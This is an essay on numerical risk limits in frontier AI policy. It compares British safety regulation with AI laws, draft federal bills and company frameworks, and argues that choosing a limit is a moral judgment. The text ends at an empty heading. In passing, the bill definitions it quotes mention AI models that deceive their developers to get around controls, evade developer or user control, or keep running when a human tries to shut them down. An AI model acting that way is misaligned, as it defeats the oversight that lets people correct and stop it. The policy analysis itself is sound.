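# Numerical risk limits in frontier AI policy and the moral judgments they contain

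## What a risk limit is and what it decides

A risk limit is a rule about how much danger an activity may create before somebody must stop or change it. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power and shipping have used numerical limits for decades. In the past few years, similar figures have appeared in laws and company policies on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Some are probabilities ("one in a million per year") and others are amounts of harm ("more than 50 deaths").

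Suppose engineers estimate that a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people. Even an excellent estimate doesn't settle whether the plant should run. Someone who wants it to run can point out that this averages to one death every ten years, and argue that this is a small number for what the plant produces. Someone who wants it closed can reply that no town should live with the chance of losing 1,000 people at once so that customers elsewhere pay less for solvents. Both have read the estimate correctly. To decide, they need a limit on how much risk is acceptable, and more engineering work can't supply one.

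### Risk, and four kinds of threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes risk from hazard in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). A hazard is a thing's potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that it will harm someone in a stated way. A drum of flammable solvent is the same hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how people store it and who works nearby.

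A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be before an activity must stop or change. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American aviation, where failures severe enough to prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

A harm threshold is an amount of harm, with no probability attached, that makes an event count under a rule. One example is the death of more than 50 people, a figure that appears in AI statutes. The threshold identifies the events a developer has to consider but does not limit how probable they may be. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes something similar, called outcome-based thresholds, in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Under this approach, a company lists the outcomes it regards as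 intolerable, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable someone to bring them about.

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers safeguards and serves as a stand-in for risk. One of Google's, quoted in the 2024 forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, is the ability to enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe cyberattacks, for instance on critical national infrastructure. In HSE's terms, this is closer to a limit on a hazard than a limit on a risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that the amount of harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared.

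A compute threshold is an even less direct measure of risk. It is set by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Compute thresholds are attractive because developers can count these operations fairly easily. But a model can be dangerous despite being small or harmless despite being large, so Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would use compute only as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

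A company that sets capability thresholds without a risk threshold still seems to face the question of how much risk is too much. Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first state a risk threshold, then build a risk model (a map of the routes by which an AI model's abilities could lead to harm), and then use the map to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. A company that skips the first step still accepts some level of risk when it releases a model, but it has not written that level down, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company would defend it.

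Anthropic's policy, as it stood in late 2025, illustrates the difficulty. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, interpreted the company's capability thresholds in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) as the upper bound of the risk Anthropic considered acceptable to manage under its existing safeguards. The Institute found no account of how Anthropic had set the thresholds, and quoted the company's admission that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold for weapons-related abilities.

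### Risk to one person and risk to many

Individual risk is the yearly probability that an activity kills one particular person, such as someone who lives near an industrial plant.

Societal risk is the relation between how often an activity causes accidents and how many people each one kills. It describes the potential loss to the whole community, regardless of who the victims are.

The same societal risk can mean very different individual risks. If the 1,000 possible victims of the plant are the entire population of one village, each villager has an individual risk of 1 in 10,000 per year. If the accident would instead kill 1,000 people at random in a city of ten million, each resident's individual risk is 1 in 100 million per year. A rule that limits only individual risk could therefore forbid the plant beside the village and allow it beside the city, even though the societal risk is the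 same, and somebody has to decide whether that is the right result.

### The British tolerability framework

HSE first published its framework for such decisions in 1988, for nuclear power stations, and later extended it to the other risks it regulates. Industries in other countries have adopted versions of it, and HSE says on its website that the principles have not changed and that it still relies on them. The framework sorts risks into three regions.

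The unacceptable region is at the top. HSE rules out an activity whose risk falls there, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. The broadly acceptable region is at the bottom. Risks there are about as small as those people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE does not usually require further measures to reduce them. The tolerable region is in between. People put up with these risks for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided that someone assesses the risks properly, reviews them periodically and keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

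HSE deliberately distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". In its usage, society tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with it to secure certain benefits, trusting that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. Some of the people exposed may still not agree without reservation to bear it. A villager can therefore say that she has never accepted the plant without contradicting the regulator's claim that society tolerates it. Calling the risk tolerable does not settle what the regulator owes her.

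HSE is also unusually open about the criteria behind its framework. It names three that regulators have used, alone or in combination. An equity criterion gives every individual an unconditional right to some level of protection, which in practice limits the risk anyone may face. A utility criterion compares the benefits of a safety measure with its cost in money. A technology criterion is met when the operator uses state-of-the-art controls. HSE thought each inadequate by itself. Comparing costs with benefits puts no upper bound on risk, and a strict technology rule would require furniture makers to install the equipment that keeps medicine factories clinically clean. So HSE combined them. Equity applies in the unacceptable region, utility predominates in the other two, and technology supplements both throughout. HSE describes the choice of boundaries between the regions as an outcome of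 deliberation and negotiation that reflects the "value preferences of stakeholders" as well as what is practicable.

### How the question reached AI policy

AI developers took on a version of the same problem on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to a set of voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

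The central promise in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, is that each company will set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company would also explain how it decided on them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. When the summit closed, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds of their own, for the first time according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

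The companies themselves were to set the thresholds at which risks would be "deemed intolerable", taking input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model.

The Frontier Model Forum reported in February 2025 that company frameworks most commonly used capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues, writing in 2024 after the summit, found that developers did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Relying on capability thresholds is reasonable because accident records for frontier AI hardly exist, and a company can test what a model can do much more easily than it can estimate how many people will die because of it. But *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, written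 as the promises came out, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had explained their existing thresholds briefly and not very helpfully, and that the other signatories had done nothing of the kind.

### Three questions that one figure can answer

People who disagree about a risk figure are often using it to answer different questions. Asking what would show each answer to be wrong helps to tell the questions apart.

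Some questions are empirical, such as how likely the accident is and how many people it would kill. Evidence can help answer them, and a better study can overturn an earlier one.

Other questions are conventional, meaning that several answers would work equally well and people only need to agree on one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, a post by the British AI Security Institute and the OECD about a session they held at the summit in early 2025, opens with everyday examples, such as how many hot days make a heatwave and how many people make a crowd. A meteorologist who picks three days where a colleague would have picked four wrongs nobody if little depends on the word. But if declaring a heatwave opens shelters for the elderly, the choice is no longer purely conventional, because it will leave some people without shelter.

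The remaining questions are moral ones about how much risk some people may impose on others, and for what purpose. The answers can be wrong even when everyone has the facts right and follows the same rule, because the people who bear the risk may have a justified complaint about it.

A single risk limit can involve an empirical question, a convention and a moral judgment. Suppose a plant's chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people must be below 1 in 10,000 per year. Whether the plant meets this limit is an empirical question. Writing the limit as 1 in 10,000 per year rather than roughly 1 in 1,000 per decade is a convention, and choosing a round number over 1 in 9,800 is mostly one too. Choosing between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 is a moral judgment. If a country has a hundred such plants, each just within the limit, it can expect such an accident about once a century under the looser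 limit and about once in a thousand years under the stricter one. Making the plants ten times safer will cost money, and the people who pay may not be the people who live nearby.

A British case shows that estimating a risk can leave open whether to regulate it. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government's safety commission consulted the public on licensing commercial providers of such trips and similar activities. According to HSE, the commission's paper noted that the historic risk of death was low and that regulators normally kept licensing for activities that would put large numbers of people at high risk if badly managed. The public still wanted licensing, apparently because it expects a very high standard of care from organisations that take charge of young people, and the regulations came into force in 1996. Even if the public was wrong to want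 licensing, a more accurate count of canoeing deaths would not have shown that.

The separation is less clean in practice. HSE acknowledges that every risk assessment requires some conventions, and that many rely on assumptions about what to include and the relative value of risks and benefits. When evidence is lacking, HSE deliberately favours safety. Values can therefore affect the estimate as well as the limit, so the three labels fit individual questions better than whole figures or documents.

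The thesis is that the figures in AI laws and company frameworks answer moral questions as well as the other two kinds. The moral questions are how many deaths a developer may risk, for whose benefit, at what price, and who is exposed. Three rival views deny this or say it doesn't matter. The first holds that the figures are measurements or follow from measurements. The second holds that they are harmless conventions. The third accepts that they involve values but holds that agreement by the right body is enough to make them correct.

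Calling a judgment moral does not imply that anyone hid it or that it is bad. Koessler and colleagues write that the ethical viewpoint behind a criterion for acceptable risk is "rarely made explicit", and participants in the AI Action Summit session thought that putting a limit into numbers can conceal the value judgments in it. Both can happen without anyone intending it. Setting a speed limit outside a school means weighing children's lives against drivers' time, and many people who have thought about that trade-off would keep the limit as it is.

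## Figures now used in AI laws, bills and company frameworks

Legislators and AI companies have written many figures into their rules on catastrophic harm. Most of them set how large a harm must be before it counts. A risk limit also depends on how likely the harm may be, but the drafters have mostly described likelihood with adjectives such as "foreseeable", "material", "imminent" and "highly unlikely".

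In the United States, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have laws on frontier models. California's covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* discusses the state definitions of "catastrophic risk" as a group and finds that an earlier federal draft largely followed them.

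Congress has not passed a comparable law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July. Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, the AEGIS Act, among lawmakers, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft's thresholds mirror California's.

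*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) collects the wording each company used in 2025. Some of it has changed since. Anthropic, for example, issued a new version of its policy in February 2026.

| Text | Figure or wording | What it fixes | How likely the harm may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (law) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Size of harm | "Foreseeable and material" |
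| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Same as California | Size of harm | "Foreseeable and material"; for an emergency halt, also "present or impending" |
| AEGIS Act (Anthropic's draft) | Same as California | Size of harm | Foreseeable and imminent |
| Dario Amodei's outline for legislation (November 2026) | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors | Time | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | A duty on each company to write its own criteria | Up to the company |
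| OpenAI, severe harm (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Size of harm | Not stated |
| OpenAI, self-improvement (2025) | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Capability | Not stated |
| xAI, misuse (2025) | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | Size of harm | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Heightened risk of severe harm" | Capability | "Heightened" |
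| Anthropic (2025) | Attackers must be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently | Strength of safeguards | "Highly unlikely" |

No row contains a probability. The harm thresholds also differ considerably. An accident that killed 60 people would meet the threshold in California's law and both federal texts, but fall below xAI's and far below OpenAI's. OpenAI used severity as one of its tests for which risks to track, so a danger that could plausibly kill 500 people might be catastrophic under California's definition but not severe under OpenAI's.

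### The words in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to harm of the stated size. The harm must also result from the model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, where that help is not publicly available; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

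A developer can apply part of the definition almost mechanically, since it covers a forecast of 60 deaths but not one of 40 deaths and no injuries. The words "foreseeable" and "material" are harder to apply, and the bill doesn't define them, though it defines 22 other terms, including "property" and "deploy". Roughly speaking, lawyers call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, and material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. A one-in-a-million chance of 60 deaths is foreseeable once a competent analyst has identified it. Whether it is material depends on how small a chance of 60 deaths a developer may ignore, which the definition doesn't specify.

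The bill requires large developers to identify "risk thresholds" for assessing whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". Koessler and colleagues would call these capability thresholds, and the word "could" adds another unspecified likelihood.

The bill does include probability in its standard for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A model meets this standard if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of both. Government-licensed private auditors would assess the largest developers against it, meaning companies that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

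Suppose a model will save 1,000 lives by speeding up drug research but has a 10% chance of causing an accident that kills 5,000 people. The expected loss is 500 lives, so on a simple count the benefits outweigh the risk and the model passes. It would pass even if everyone the accident might kill lived in a country where the drugs will never be sold. The definition sets no upper bound on risk, which is the gap HSE saw in cost-benefit tests.

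Officials might add a probability later, because the bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security who would write minimum requirements for company frameworks and for the auditors' assessments. The same official could raise the amounts of computing power, revenue and spending that bring a developer under the Act, and would have to review those amounts at least every two years, considering inflation among other factors. The clause that grants this power doesn't mention the 50 deaths or the $1 billion in damage. The drafters therefore provided for updating the figures that determine who is covered but left the figures for how much harm counts fixed in the statute, although inflation will also erode the value of the $1 billion.

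The bill sets a lower threshold for requiring developers to disclose an incident than for allowing the government to act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post on the bill, points out that three of its four definitions of a "critical safety incident" require no harm. These cover unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", so that definition still includes a threshold of likelihood, set by the word "materially". The government may halt a model only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion.

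No known AI incident has been that large. In early November 2026, the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* noted that the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused neither widespread deaths nor a billion dollars in damage. A government that uses such a power before a disaster will therefore have to rely on a forecast, and the forecast probability of harm will matter a great deal.

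### How the AEGIS draft would stop a model

The AEGIS draft puts more decisions between a forecast and a halt. First, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically assess the developer and its models. The developer may pay them if the payment does not depend on the result. If they conclude that a model poses an "imminent enumerated risk", they must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The enumerated risks are narrower than the FRONTIER Act's because, as reported, they must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

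Commerce is then the only federal body that may seek a halt, and the draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Commerce cannot order a halt itself. It must petition a federal court and argue in detail, independently of any evaluator's findings, that the model poses the risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, reads the draft as also requiring Commerce to show why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. His comments appear on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

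A judge of the federal district court in Washington would issue the order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, quotes two instructions to the court. The court must decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, so it weighs the evidence afresh instead of asking whether the officials' view was reasonable. It must also consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Calvin complains that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

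Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could help a small group release a pathogen that would kill 60 people. (Exactly 50 deaths, with no other casualties, would not meet the threshold, which is *more than* 50.) Most people would think it matters whether the chance of such an attack is 1% or 0.01% per month. If nobody intervenes for a year, the chance of an attack is about 11% at the higher rate and about 0.1% at the lower.

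Much of the draft's test gives the same result whether the estimated chance of an attack this month is 0.01% or 1%. The death toll exceeds 50 either way, and a biological weapon is on the list of causes. The attack is foreseeable in both cases because the evaluator has foreseen it. The remaining condition is "imminent", which can apply to either the risk or the harm, so two careful judges could accept the same estimate and reach opposite results. If the risk must be imminent, a danger that exists today qualifies, and Commerce could go to court even at 0.01%. If the harm must be imminent, the developer can answer that there is a 99% chance nobody will die this month, and Commerce might lose even at 1%.

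The FRONTIER Act has the same gap in its definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This seems to require that the risk be near, rather than the catastrophe. A 0.01% chance of catastrophe that exists now would then be imminent, and only the word "material" could exclude it.

The two tests of imminence also don't distinguish between harms above the threshold. A 0.01% chance of six million deaths amounts to 600 deaths on average, while the same chance of 60 deaths amounts to 0.006. The judge would presumably consider the number of deaths when weighing the consequences of an order, since the point of the petition is to prevent them. But the passages Hashim quotes set no rate for trading a chance of deaths against a developer's losses. Even if Commerce could prove that its 1% was exactly right, the judge would still have to decide whether 1% was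 enough.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out of the statute. An evaluator's estimate of 1% could easily be 0.1% or 10%, given how little anyone knows about accidents of this kind. With a cut-off at 1%, both sides would argue about an estimate that nobody can check, and an evaluator paid by the developer could keep the developer under the cut-off by reporting 0.9%. Courts are also used to defining words such as "imminent" case by case. But until judges have decided some cases, neither developers nor the people exposed can know what chance of 60 deaths the law permits, and there may not be many petitions before a serious accident.

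The AEGIS draft would have a judge decide whether 1% was enough, while the FRONTIER Act would leave that decision to a political appointee, the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

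Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the AEGIS draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but wrote that someone who takes safety seriously might still want a weaker emergency power if they didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, because in June 2026 the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* attributes the interruption to export controls, which do not depend on any finding about 50 deaths.

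Bullock was harsher about the evaluators, whom the draft would not require to be licensed. He expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. If he is right, evaluators would underestimate likelihood at the first step, and Commerce might never learn from their reports about a model with a 1% chance of killing 60 people. Hashim adds that the draft would never allow Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Officials could later replace an adjective with a number under the FRONTIER Act, but doing so under AEGIS would take another act of Congress.

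### Where the bills stand

None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in that month's elections, while the White House remained Republican. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the outgoing Congress ends in January, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act.

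Within days of the leak, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of its draft. Its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on preemption (federal law overriding state law) was "not precise enough". The leaked draft would override parts of state frontier AI laws, and Hashim thinks it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argues that this would leave the public less protected than now. In early November, Baker Botts still described the draft as early and private.

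Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a different outline on 30 November. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that he now wants federal law to set minimum requirements and let states adopt stricter ones. Under the outline, the government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists mandatory safety thresholds among the proposals.

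The figure that news reports took from the outline was a delay of 60 to 90 days before developers use a frontier model to help build its successors. This would give researchers more time for safety testing, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. A delay is easy to check and may well reduce risk, but by itself it does not determine what a developer should do if the testing finds a 1% chance of catastrophe.

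John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, has worked on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators had discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This "duty of care" is a familiar legal idea that again relies on an adjective, "reasonable". The draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, thought it unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before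 the election.

Some other proposals use triggers that don't require estimating the likelihood of harm. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar sets a capability threshold. It would ban the release of "superintelligence", which it defines by abilities such as speeding up AI research or continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown when an AI system causes certain catastrophic incidents. The Secretary would not need to forecast anything, but some people would already have been harmed by then.

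### The EU Code and the company frameworks

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each signatory must give the EU's AI Office a framework that includes criteria for deciding when a systemic risk is acceptable, but the Code gives no number for these criteria. Two companies with the same evidence could therefore adopt different limits, and both might comply.

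California's law is partly similar. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. In both places, then, part of what the law requires depends on what companies have chosen to write down.

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the French non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 companies that had published frameworks after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria. The criteria fell under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. A company scored 0% on a criterion that its framework did not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower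 score than "we will". One researcher scored three of the headings, another scored governance, and two more then checked the results for consistency.

Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that followed the group's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

One group of criteria covered risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Meta scored 22% on it, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Eight of the 12 companies scored at least 25% for describing in words what they would not tolerate. Meta scored 75% because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it meant to prevent in each area of risk. The highest score for a tolerance that combined severity with probability was 10%. Meta received this score for expressing hope that others would work on quantifying risks and benefits,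 and OpenAI received it for its definition of severe harm, although the assessors could not tell what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

The companies also did not explain where their tolerances came from. Nearly all scored 0% for seeking outside guidance or public input, and for justifying departures from industry norms. Google DeepMind scored 10% for seeking input because it mentioned relevant research and information shared in industry forums.

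These scores need some caution. The benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the assessors, and it reflects practices that industries such as aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The assessors acknowledge that reasonable people could score the same passage differently, and that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They checked whether a commitment existed, not whether it was strict enough, so a high score would not show that a limit was good. But it is much easier to verify that a framework contains no probability than that it deserves a score of 25% rather than 50%, and the absence of a probability doesn't depend on whether one accepts the benchmark. The larger limitation is the scores' age, since they describe the frameworks of 2025.

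The companies used words in place of probabilities. Anthropic's policy at the time required safeguards that would make attackers "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. G42 used the same words about the theft of its model weights. Meta aimed to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining moderate, and Cohere rated the likelihood of various harms on a scale from low to very high. Such words can guide people who share an understanding of them, but an outsider who learned that an attack had a 2% chance of success would not know whether Anthropic would call that highly unlikely.

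The clauses about competitors were similarly imprecise. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to judge their safeguards against what other developers were doing. Anthropic explained that if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, the risk Anthropic itself added "would be small", and it might then lower its requirements. It did not specify how small the added risk would have to be.

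Google DeepMind went furthest in declining to set a limit. It tied its main capability levels to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It described its levels for misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend) as exploratory and attached no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them. That is at least candid, and it may be accurate, since nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. But Google DeepMind kept developing models in the meantime, and so accepted some of that risk.

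Companies that did commit to numbers tended to choose things they could measure. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement compares the speed of progress with its speed in 2024. Naver promised to evaluate its models every three months, or whenever their performance increased sixfold. NVIDIA came closer to calculating risk, with a score that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but the assessors found no apparent connection between the score and any scenario of how harm would occur.

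A company can withdraw even a measurable threshold. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

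## The argument that setting a limit is a moral judgment

Evidence alone may never supply the probabilities missing from AI rules, because setting a limit is arguably also a moral judgment. One explanation for their absence is that nobody has measured the risks well enough yet. If that were the whole explanation, legislators could write the numbers into the statute once they had better evidence.

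1. A risk estimate gives the probability and size of the harms that an activity may cause.
2. No set of risk estimates entails that anyone may impose those risks on other people.
3. Whoever sets a risk limit permits others to impose risks up to that limit.
4. Setting a risk limit therefore requires a further premise about how much risk some people may impose on others, and for what purpose.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, which applies a point philosophers usually trace to David Hume, that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only describe how things are. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) made a practical version of the point. They wrote that even for well-documented hazards, such as car accidents, the hard facts "can only go so far towards developing policy" before somebody has to use judgment.

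The argument shows that every limit has a moral premise, but many such premises are uncontroversial. Even an estimate of zero deaths shows that an activity is permissible only when combined with the assumption that people may do what harms nobody, which almost everyone accepts. The argument matters for choices like the one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per year, where people who agree about every estimate can still disagree about the limit.

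The third premise needs a qualification, because staying below a limit does not always bring permission. HSE expects operators to keep reducing a tolerable risk until it is ALARP. Crossing a limit may also have mild consequences. Koessler and colleagues suggest that it could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. California's figure of 50 deaths likewise does not permit anyone to cause 40, since the ordinary law on negligence and homicide still applies. In setting that figure, the legislature decided which possible deaths justify special duties for AI developers. That is a judgment about how much protection people get, but a milder one than permission to risk their lives.

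The premise best fits rules that let a company release any model whose risk is below the limit. It also applies to companies without a written limit, because they still accept some risk whenever they release a model.

The further premise has to be moral if a company is to justify its limit to a person who might die because of its model, since the company needs a premise about what it owes her. The company could choose its limit for another reason, such as avoiding lawsuits. That would explain its choice but give her no reason to put up with the risk.

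### Three ways to find a level

Some people would reject the second premise because they think researchers can discover the acceptable level of risk. Koessler and colleagues found three main methods in use: inferring a level from the risks people already take, copying other industries, and comparing costs with benefits.

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, used the first method in a 1969 paper in the journal *Science*. *Comparative risk analysis of technological hazards (a review)* (Kates and Kasperson, 1983) dates the comparative study of technological risks to this paper. Starr assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities by trial and error, so the balance could be inferred from death records and economic data. Economists call this approach revealed preference. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times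 greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with similar benefits.

Otway and Cohen, in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined whether Starr's quantitative results were valid. Suppose they were, and that driving, a voluntary activity, kills 1 in 10,000 people a year in a country of 300 million. Someone who wants to derive a limit for AI from this must decide whether people are exposed to AI voluntarily. Assuming AI's benefits are similar to those of driving, the limit would be 30,000 deaths a year if exposure is voluntary and 30 if it is not. Many people choose to use a chatbot, but someone who dies in a pandemic that a chatbot helped to start may never have used one, and road statistics don't settle whether her exposure counts as voluntary.

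The method also depends on the premise that if people have put up with a risk, others may impose a similar one on them. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work in the valley. His choice shows which of his options he thought best, but not that the options were fair or that the mine's owner was right to offer them.

Copying an existing limit is the most common method. According to Koessler and colleagues, many regulators use the same limit on individual risk, one in a million per year, but limits for large accidents vary much more. In a survey they cite, the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year, for British transport of dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion per year, for Swiss installations and tunnels. An AI regulator who copies a limit has to choose between these figures, and the British one accepts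 a risk 100,000 times greater than the Swiss one.

To choose well, the regulator needs to know that the other industry's limit was justified and that AI resembles that industry in the morally relevant respects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal because coal was the competing way to generate electricity. The comparison is sensible if the alternative to a nuclear plant is a coal plant, but it doesn't show that the number of people coal kills is acceptable. A regulator who thought that number too high would want nuclear power to kill fewer people than coal does.

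Regulators are careful about applying risk limits from one field to another. HSE warns that its criteria for accidents with many deaths apply directly only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying them to an AI model therefore seems to need further argument. Some participants in the AI Action Summit session had similar doubts about using limits from nuclear power and aviation, because AI models change quickly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss limits. That is a good reason to start discussing limits for AI, but it doesn't help anyone choose the number.

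Cost-benefit analysis is the rarest of the three. Koessler and colleagues describe an example from shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit to society would outweigh the risk of one death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured benefit by company revenue.

Suppose airlines earn $2 billion in revenue per passenger death. By that ratio, a shipping company with $10 billion in revenue would be allowed to cause five deaths a year. If it doubled its fares without losing any customers, it would be allowed ten, even though it carried the same people to the same ports. The method also assumes that one person's benefit can make up for another's death. Koessler and colleagues add that revenue from AI may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. For example, a company that gave away a cure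 would be allowed no additional deaths for it.

*A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* blames such results on the political and ethical biases of the people who use the method. This is partly right, because an analyst can count benefits that nobody pays for, or give extra weight to deaths among people who gain nothing, and the arithmetic still works. Cost-benefit analysis also has the advantage of making her moral premise easier to see. But it cannot provide that premise, so she still has to choose the weights herself.

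### Accepting options

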